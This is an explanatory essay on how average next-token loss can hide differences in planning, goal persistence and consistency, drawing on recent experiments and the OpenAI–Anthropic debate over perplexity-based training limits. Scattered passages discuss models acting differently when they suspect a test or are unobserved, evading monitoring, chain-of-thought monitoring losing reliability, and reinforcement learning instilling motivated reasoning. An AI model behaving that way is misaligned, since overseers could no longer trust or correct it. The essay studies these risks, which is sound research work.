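# What aggregate training loss misses about long-range structure and goal-relevant behavior

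## What training loss measures

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Training loss is the model's average error in those predictions. Developers use it to track training, choose between designs and plan larger models, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a basis for safety standards shared between companies.

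Training loss is an average over ordinary text, most of which takes little skill to predict. Some of the things people most want to know about a model are whether it can plan several steps, pursue a goal through a long task, and act consistently in situations that differ only on the surface. These abilities matter at only a few points in the text, or in situations the text doesn't contain. In principle, a model could gain or lose any of them with almost no change in its loss. But small changes in the loss may also be exactly where such gains appear. Experiments are needed to decide between these possibilities, though we can already learn a good deal from how the loss is calculated.

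### From probabilities to a single number

At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the toy model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss on this token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

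The technical name for this quantity is cross-entropy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Averaging over the T tokens of a text gives the aggregate loss:

L = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of L. An average loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between seven or eight equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for L. Both measures are computed per token, so they depend on how the software splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this makes it hard to compare models with very different tokenizers.

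L can't fall to zero on real text, because nobody could predict every next token. Suppose p is the true probability of a token in its context and q is the model's. The expected loss is the average of −ln q, which equals the average of −ln p plus the average of ln(p/q). The first part is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. The second part is the KL divergence, which training reduces and which reaches zero only when q matches p exactly.

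To compute the loss at position 500, the software gives the model the true first 499 tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and developers use it both to train models and to score them on text. When a model generates text for a user, it instead adds each token it picks to its input before picking the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about what such models can learn have often conflated these two processes.

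### Which text, and which stage of training

Developers compute the same average on two kinds of text. Training loss comes from the text they use to adjust the parameters. Held-out loss, also called validation or test loss, comes from text they keep out of training. If a model goes through its training text only once, the two losses stay close, since every batch is new to the model. They separate when developers reuse text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling.

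So held-out loss is the better guide, and it's the one companies compare over time. OpenAI, for instance, scored 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

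Those 13 scores belong to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict general text, much of it from the web. The next stage is fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy too, but on different text, so a fine-tuning loss of 1.5 and a pretraining loss of 1.5 are barely comparable. The last stage is commonly reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. People may supply the reward by choosing between two responses.

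Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be honest and harmless assistants. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the figure is missing "at least half the picture". A developer can easily close part of this gap by computing the finished model's loss on held-out text, but that measurement could still miss some of what the model has learned.

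### Why developers rely on it

Measuring loss takes almost no extra work. Training already requires computing the model's probabilities, and the right answers are in the text, so nobody needs to write test questions or grade responses.

Held-out loss is also much steadier than benchmark accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) evaluated models of three sizes on eight common benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints of the same model, especially in small models. An engineer who used these scores to choose between two settings would often be relying on noise. Where the benchmark results did form a clear curve, the best setting was nearly the same as the one chosen by held-out loss.

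Training loss is also predictable. Since the late 2010s, researchers have found that it falls along a smooth power law as training computation increases. The best-known formula, called Chinchilla after a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, adds three terms: a floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the training text grows. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Chinchilla describes the runs it was fitted to well but is worse at predicting larger runs left out of the fit. The largest of these used 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes per update, gave better predictions for runs using up to 1,000 times as much computation as those it was fitted to. The largest models in that test had about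 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but no benchmark of planning or honesty has comparable forecasts.

Training loss is clearly related to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text tend to have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. It also reports that the relation between loss and a given ability isn't always predictable, and that ability doesn't always rise as loss falls.

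### Plans, goals and consistency as things to test

An experimenter can test a version of each of the three properties by observing a model's behavior, without first settling the argument over whether a machine can really plan or have goals.

A model plans several steps ahead when it correctly makes an early choice that depends on a later one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call problems "lookahead tasks" if they require working out a later token before an earlier one. Finding a route is a simple example. Several roads leave the starting point but only one reaches the destination, so the first turn depends on the end of the route, while the remaining turns may only require following the road. The experimenter scores the first turn on maps the model hasn't seen before.

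A persistent goal is an aim that keeps shaping a model's choices long after the text that introduced it, and even when the usual means of reaching it no longer work. To test for one, an experimenter can give the model a task, add a long stretch of unrelated work, block the obvious route, and check whether later actions still serve the original aim. Repeating a phrase about the aim doesn't count. The aim may come from the user's instructions or from training, and an aim from training is more worrying if nobody intended it.

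Cross-context consistency means acting the same way in situations that are equivalent in the respects that matter. To measure it, an experimenter writes pairs of situations that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the language of the request or a hint that the exchange is a test, and counts how often the model's behavior differs between the two. A model that behaves badly in both is still consistent, so observers can use the measure to judge how far to trust what they have already seen, but not whether the behavior is good.

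All three are relations between parts of a model's behavior, often parts that are far apart. Cross-entropy measures the loss on each token separately, given its context, and then averages these losses.

### How much an average can hide

Suppose that a model changes in some way, and that the change affects a fraction f of the tokens in a test set. Suppose also that the loss on each affected token moves by at most D nats, up or down, and that the loss on every other token stays put. With T tokens in all, fT of them have moved. The sum of the losses has then moved by at most fT × D, and dividing by T gives the bound:

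change in aggregate loss ≤ f × D

If a model's probability for the right token falls from 0.5 to 0.01 at one token in 1,000, the loss on each of these tokens rises by ln(0.5/0.01) = ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The aggregate loss rises by 3.91/1,000, or 0.0039 nats. If the average was 2 nats, that is an increase of 0.2%, and perplexity goes from 7.39 to 7.42.

An improvement of only 0.0039 nats on each of the other 999 tokens would cancel this out, leaving the aggregate loss unchanged. That is equivalent to raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.502. A long training run could easily produce that improvement, and the aggregate loss could fall throughout the collapse.

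Whether 0.0039 nats is small depends on the comparison. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained 80-million-parameter models three times at each of several settings, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the loss between seeds ranged from 0.004 to 0.015 nats, so the whole collapse in the example would be indistinguishable from variation between seeds. *Nexus* (2026), a comparison of training methods, treats a difference in loss as non-trivial only above 0.01. But OpenAI's held-out loss fell by just 0.022 a year for most of the period that Cotra and Denain studied, and at that rate 0.0039 is about two months of progress, or nine days at the 2026 rate. This comparison is crude, since the 2-nat average is invented and OpenAI's test material was its own code, but it is a reason not to dismiss changes in the third decimal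 place.

Random seeds add noise to comparisons between models trained separately, but not to a comparison of one model before and after a change, scored on the same tokens. With a large enough test set, a researcher making the second kind of comparison can detect a difference of 0.0039 nats, but can't tell from the average which tokens account for it. The average can rise by the same amount whether one token in 1,000 becomes nearly impossible to predict or every token becomes very slightly harder.

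The bound also applies when a model acquires a rare and valuable skill. Its loss would fall only slightly, which is a good reason to take small falls seriously. The bound is restrictive only when f × D is small. If better planning improved one token in ten by a full nat, aggregate loss would fall by 0.1 nats, which would be easy to notice. Researchers have to measure how many tokens in ordinary text depend on planning, on a lasting aim or on material far back.

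### Three reasons for a miss

Dilution can hide a real change even when the test set contains the affected tokens, because they are too few to move the average much. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some string with complete certainty however long the string becomes, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them tends to zero. For example, suppose a model has to copy a long row of zeros that ends in a single one. If it writes only zeros, its answer is wrong, but nearly every token is right, and its one mistake adds less to the average loss as the row gets longer. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in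 a small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The remedy for dilution is to look at the loss on individual tokens, or to average over fewer, better-chosen ones.

That remedy is useless when the change occurs only in contexts absent from the test set. A model might behave differently after one particular phrase, or in one kind of conversation, and if the held-out text contains nothing similar, f is zero. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built a benchmark from many separate domains of text because they would not assume that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. Losses on two datasets can even move in opposite directions. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes models trained to predict data about cells, written out as sequences of tokens. As pretraining went on, the loss on broad held-out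 data fell smoothly while the loss on a narrower set of cells, from a benchmark the researchers cared about, got worse. This happened at every model and dataset size they tested. The same pattern may not appear in every language model, but the loss was ordinary next-token cross-entropy, and the broad figure alone did not reveal the problem. To detect a change in contexts the test set lacks, someone has to find or write those contexts, which requires suspecting in advance what they might be.

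Some changes appear only when the model acts on its own output. Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a text that somebody else wrote. When it generates text itself, it may write a token that the true text would never have contained. Teacher-forced scoring on that text doesn't measure what the model does next, including whether it notices the slip or lets errors compound. The same applies to a model that runs commands on a computer, where each action changes what the model reads next. This gap between loss and behavior exists only because all real models' next-token probabilities are slightly wrong. As Bachmann and Nagarajan explain, the chain rule makes a whole text's probability the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would also generate whole texts with exactly the right probabilities.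 A model's own mistakes could be counted among the contexts missing from the test set, but no fixed test set can supply them, because they change whenever the model does. Measuring how a model responds to its own mistakes therefore requires running it.

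## Models with nearly equal loss and different abilities

If loss measured everything that matters about a language model, two models with the same loss would have the same abilities. Researchers have tested this on small models, where they can hold the loss equal and vary one part of the training at a time. Large models allow only a rougher comparison. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published losses for their models going back several years, and they disagree about how to use the figures.

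### Models that can't predict any better

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models whose losses were equal because all of them had nearly reached the lowest possible loss. Nobody knows that minimum for natural text, so they generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate. One was a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. Another was a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that each emit a word. The most realistic was OPT, an existing language model, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The minimum loss was 3.196 on the grammar's text, 3.758 on the hidden Markov model's and 1.865 on OPT's.

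Liu and colleagues trained networks of 2 million to 730 million parameters on this text until the loss stopped falling. The networks learned to fill in a masked word from the words on both sides of it. Today's chatbots learn to predict the next word instead, but both kinds of training minimise cross-entropy. The researchers then gave each network a new task, such as identifying the hidden state behind a word or judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They either fine-tuned the whole network or froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations, a method called linear probing.

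Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had leveled off, both in a 41-million-parameter model trained on text generated by the grammar and in a 235-million-parameter model trained on text generated by OPT. Larger models also beat smaller ones at almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues then trained some networks with an extra objective, designed to make them worse at the new tasks without harming their predictions. These networks matched the loss of the normal ones but did worse on the new tasks.

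They also considered a pure look-up table, a model whose internal representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities for the missing word. No model can have a lower loss. But in their experiments, a linear probe did better on the activations of an ordinary trained network than on this list. Some earlier theories had explained the success of pretraining by assuming that a linear classifier could solve the later tasks from the correct probabilities alone.

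Liu and colleagues explain that many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same predictions, and that the training algorithm favors some over others. Researchers call a setting flat if small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Liu and colleagues measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. They prove that ordinary training on small random batches favors flatter settings once the loss is at its minimum. Among networks with equal loss, the flatter ones did better on the new tasks. So a network can keep changing and improving after its loss stops falling.

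A network at the loss floor gives the right probability at every position, so two such networks have the same loss on each token as well as on average. Dilution therefore can't account for this result, since splitting the loss by token would still show no difference. The networks arrive at their predictions differently, so they also differ in what they can easily learn next. This matters a great deal to a company about to fine-tune them, but not to anyone who uses them only to predict more of the same text.

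The result may not hold for large models. The effect was clearest close to the floor, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching the floor on real, large-scale text is not yet computationally feasible. Further from the floor, models have more left to learn from the text, and differences in loss may account for more of the differences in ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports this tendency for models trained on the same mix of text. But there are exceptions outside artificial data too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues, in which deep, narrow Transformers did better on later tasks than wide, shallow ones with the same pretraining loss. A Transformer passes its input through its layers in order, so a deeper one can carry out more steps in sequence before it produces a token.

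### A warm-up with a stack

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to current practice, since their models predicted the next token of ordinary web text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, they trained small models on an artificial task before training them on any language. The task simulates a stack, a form of computer memory in which the last item added is the first to come out. Each training example is a random series of instructions to add an item ("push") or remove one ("pop"), followed by the items left in the stack. After push A, push B, pop, push C, the right answer is A C. To predict it, a model has to keep track of the stack through the entire series.

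The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the language training that followed. Shinnick and colleagues then trained the models on educational web pages, using 20 tokens per parameter, and fine-tuned them on 20,000 questions from one of three question-answering benchmarks. The comparison models skipped the warm-up but were otherwise the same. The researchers tested models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and repeated the process with three random seeds for pretraining and three for fine-tuning.

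All three benchmarks contain "multi-hop" questions, which take several facts to answer. To name the mayor of the town where a novelist was born, a model must first identify the town. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm-up raised scores on MuSiQue and HotpotQA at both model sizes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger. The biggest gain was 3.9 points, by the smaller model on MuSiQue. Loss on held-out web text was about the same with and without the warm-up at 135 million parameters, and slightly worse with it at 360 million.

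Models with the warm-up did better on every category of question dominated by chains, where each step needs the answer to the previous one, but had no consistent advantage on questions that required comparing or combining separate facts. Shinnick and colleagues examined this more closely with a synthetic task in which a model receives a randomly ordered list of the connections between ten points in a loop and must find the point one to four steps from a given start. After fine-tuning, small models that had begun with the stack task were almost perfect at every distance. Models pretrained only on language still failed at four steps, although their language loss was similar or slightly lower.

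The strongest evidence that loss was missing something comes from a variant of the warm-up in which Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue. In a queue, the first item added is the first to come out, so the example above ends in B C. The change is tiny, and loss during language training was similar, but the models that began with the queue did worse on the question-answering benchmarks than models with no warm-up. An engineer choosing between the two warm-ups by held-out loss would have had no reason to prefer the stack, which helped.

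Presenting the stack examples before the language text worked far better than mixing the two, and presenting them after language training gave no benefit. The researchers also shuffled the values within each block of the warmed-up parameters, which preserves their overall size and spread. On the loop task, these models did significantly worse than those with the intact parameters, so the benefit depended on what the models had learned about stacks as well as on the size and spread of their parameters.

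Following a chain is a component of planning, but it isn't the lookahead described earlier, in which an early choice depends on a later one. The models were also tiny by current standards. And because they were scored only after fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the warmed-up models could already follow longer chains or just learned to do so faster. If they already could, the web text may have contained too few chains for the skill to affect the average loss, which would be dilution. If they only learned faster, they are more like Liu and colleagues' networks, and no breakdown of the pretraining loss would reveal the advantage.

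### Confidence and accuracy

Loss can also rank two models in the wrong order because it depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues plotted combinations of confidence and accuracy that give the same perplexity. They found that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the extra confidence.

Suppose that every token is either a zero or a one. A model that always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, has a loss of

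−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.325

Another model is right 92% of the time but always gives its preferred answer 0.99. Its loss is

−0.92 × ln 0.99 − 0.08 × ln 0.01 = 0.378

The second model is more accurate, but its loss is higher because each confident mistake adds a lot to it. The first model is still the better choice for someone who needs good probabilities, while the second is better for someone who only uses the top answer. So a small difference in loss between two models may reflect a difference in calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy, rather than a difference in ability.

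### OpenAI's case for a limit based on loss

These experiments were small, and companies might reasonably ignore them if loss tracked ability well enough at the largest scale. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November 2026 that it does. The argument starts from the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent, since a model that gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next can be used to store the same text in fewer bits. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in modern AI are ways of using the intelligence that this process creates. Progress in compression would then be the best single guide to progress in AI.

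OpenAI says it has privately tracked its models' log-perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On the company's held-out code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

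If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and 0.76 to 47%. So GPT-4 and a model doing new mathematics differed by only about seven percentage points in the probability they gave to the correct next token of OpenAI's code.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. Loss is attractive as a warning sign mainly because a fall in loss suggests that a model has learned something even if nobody can name it, while a benchmark covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include.

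The proposal is for companies to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable as models improve.

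*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also summarises problems with the idea. Losses are hard to compare between companies, aren't tied to any evaluation that people could use to decide what action to take, and leave out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low they can go. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small.

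Comparing loss across companies is hard partly because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models compress a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 20 nats. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other splits it into 40, the losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem if both companies test on the same text.

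### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that because the curve comes from Anthropic's code, readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

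The evidence compares each model's loss with its score on an internal capability index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted this index from a public one, adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they weren't all run on the same tests. The figures below come from the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post.

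| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

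GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points on the index. The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains the public version of the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though o1 and o3 each score about the same on both (142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch AI's). If a point means roughly the same on both, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress by the best models.

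GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, but it scores 12 points lower. Ranking by loss therefore puts the two models in the wrong order, and anyone who used it to decide which needed more caution would have chosen the weaker one.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to that training. OpenAI's losses are for base models, so they can't reflect the training's effects.

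This makes Kaplan's examples weaker evidence about averages than they first appear, because any measurement taken halfway through training would miss the second half. Shinnick and colleagues' comparison is more informative here, since their models differed before language training and went through the same fine-tuning after it. But a regulator or rival company with access only to base-model losses faces an equally serious practical problem whichever explanation is right.

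Measuring the finished model's loss wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference in ability either. In a post reported by overfeed.news, Pachocki states that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. A model can use its written reasoning to solve problems it couldn't otherwise solve, but it can't write any when loss is measured with teacher forcing. Much of what reinforcement learning adds therefore appears only when a model works from its own output.

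### How much ability improves at a fixed loss

Estimating how large this effect usually is takes more than a handful of models. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated it from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's perplexity on text written after its training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict the score from the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date.

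The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. According to it, a model released a year later than another with the same base-model perplexity would tend to score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52% of that pace would have continued with perplexity held fixed (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

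Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov calls far from certain. The developers of the models in the sample were free to improve both pretraining and later training. Under a real cap, developers could no longer improve pretraining and would presumably put more effort into later training.

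The date in Ivanov's formula stands for everything that improved over those 18 months except perplexity. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the date would also include the effect of any pretraining improvement that, like the stack warm-up, prepared models better for later training without lowering their loss. The study can't separate these two effects.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, suggested that the sharp fall in OpenAI's figures in 2026 might be an artifact of the measurement. For example, recent training may put more weight on code, so that a test on code exaggerates the improvement. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three were strongly correlated and gave much the same answer. At least among open models, then, testing on code doesn't seem to distort the relation between loss and ability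 very much.

Capability indices stayed on their earlier trend through the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain describe. To explain this, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If ability depends both on how good each prediction is and on how much a model gains from writing a longer answer, faster improvement in one can offset slower improvement in the other, with little effect on the index. This is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its note on this as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

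### What a limit would encourage

Kaplan's other two objections concern what companies would do if they had to stay above a certain loss. They could change the loss without changing the model's abilities much, by changing how they train it or format the test. They would also have a reason to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

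Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the first problem. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur there. An auditor would spot this at once, but a developer could use subtler methods, such as multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This keeps the ranking of tokens the same but makes the model overconfident, like the more accurate model in the example above. An auditor who suspected this could undo it by rescaling the scores. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cases where nobody could say whether a company was cheating, such as a switch to a training objective other than next-token prediction.

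*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) describes a danger that supports Kaplan's remaining objection. A model may have learned from its pretraining text to think in a broadly well-intentioned way. If developers then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, using thoughts that sound well-intentioned to justify whatever achieves the goal. Reinforcement learning applies this kind of pressure. So a limit on loss could push companies toward the part of training most likely to change a model's goals, while the loss stayed the same.

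oaoage reports that Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. The ability to evade monitoring bears most directly on goals and consistency, because a model could act differently when it thinks nobody is watching without any change in its loss on ordinary code. But someone has to design the tests, and the tests could miss the capabilities that Pachocki hopes to anticipate without naming.

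Larsen and colleagues still think loss limits would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance. The limits don't cover later training, but they see this as a reason to add other limits rather than to reject this one. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit then ended or a company broke it, all of those discoveries could come into use together, and capabilities could jump.

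### Why the last small falls may matter most

The evidence so far concerns models with the same loss, but Pachocki's argument is mainly about models whose loss has fallen, where even a small fall could be very important. The writer Gwern Branwen set out the classic version of this argument in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Early in training, a model learns which letters and words are common, then how to spell and punctuate, and then which words tend to appear together. These patterns are everywhere, so learning them lowers the loss quickly. The model can avoid the remaining errors only by knowing facts, following an argument or remembering what happened many pages ago. Each kind of error affects few words, so learning to avoid it lowers the average loss very little, even though these are the most important abilities on Branwen's account.

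In code, for example, many tokens are brackets, indentation and names that have already appeared, which a fairly weak model can predict. The tokens that are harder to predict are those where the programmer made a decision, such as which function to call or which unusual case to handle first. A model that predicts these decisions well must in some way represent what the program is for, and perhaps what the programmer intends to write next. If so, a lower loss on OpenAI's codebase partly reflects how well a model follows other people's plans.

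Part of the loss is the entropy of the text, which sets a floor that no model can get below. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have cut the avoidable loss from 0.31 to 0.16, or by nearly half. If it were 0.3, the same fall would have cut the avoidable loss from 0.61 to 0.46, or by about a quarter. Nobody knows the floor, so nobody can say which estimate is closer, but in both cases the avoidable loss fell by a larger share than the total loss, which fell by about 16%.

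Some evidence from large models also supports this side. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Longer written reasoning is an unlikely explanation for that gain. One comparison in Kaplan's own table also favors Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 works through problems at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 10 points higher. With the reasoning models set aside, the model with lower loss is more capable, and a difference in the second decimal place of loss goes with a substantial difference in capability. This is only one pair of models, but it is consistent with Ivanov's estimate that 52% of the open models' progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity, since falling perplexity is the natural explanation for most of the rest.

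OpenAI's recent models provide evidence for both sides. Base-model loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training. The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. The mathematical breakthroughs came after this fall, as one would expect from Pachocki's argument. But they also came after three years of work on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that varies pretraining or reinforcement learning while holding the other fixed.

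Much of the disagreement is about what reinforcement learning does. It might mainly draw out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, in which case the base model's loss would indicate how far later training could take it. Pachocki's description of other methods as harnessing the intelligence of the compressor suggests something like this view. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might create abilities the base model never had. Even if the first view is right, the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that a base model's potential can be at least 22 index points above what its developers have so far drawn out. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a further fall in loss would still be worth watching for, but its absence would give little assurance that models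 won't reach that level.

The argument from the last small falls in loss also doesn't establish that any particular small fall reflects a deep ability, because the average would also drop if a model became very slightly better calibrated on common words. When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as thezvi records. A model with a loss of 0.76 started doing important mathematics, but researchers learned this by watching it do so. To find out in advance whether a fall came from grasping the structure of long texts, they would need to know which tokens had become easier to predict and whether those tokens depended on distant text.

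## What shuffled text shows about long-range structure

Researchers can use a shuffled-data control to test whether a model's predictions depend on the order of distant text. They scramble the text at one scale, keep as much else as they can, and measure the loss again. Shuffling the words inside each sentence of a novel destroys the grammar but keeps the plot, because the sentences still come in the right order. Shuffling the chapters disrupts the plot but leaves the grammar intact. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats per token, the original order was reducing that model's loss on that text by that amount.

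Some experimenters scramble the earlier part of a trained model's input at test time, leaving the recent text and the tokens the model has to predict unchanged. This measures how much the model uses the order of the earlier text, but it can overestimate this, since a model that has never seen scrambled text may predict badly just because the input is unfamiliar. Other experimenters train a new model on scrambled text and compare it with one trained on normal text, which measures how much a model can learn without the order.

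### Scrambling what a trained model reads

In an early experiment on an LSTM, a type of network common before the Transformer, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*) shuffled, replaced or dropped earlier words at test time and measured the rise in perplexity. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. It was very sensitive to word order in the most recent sentence, but the order of words more than 50 tokens back made no difference. The researchers concluded that the model represented distant text only as a rough topic.

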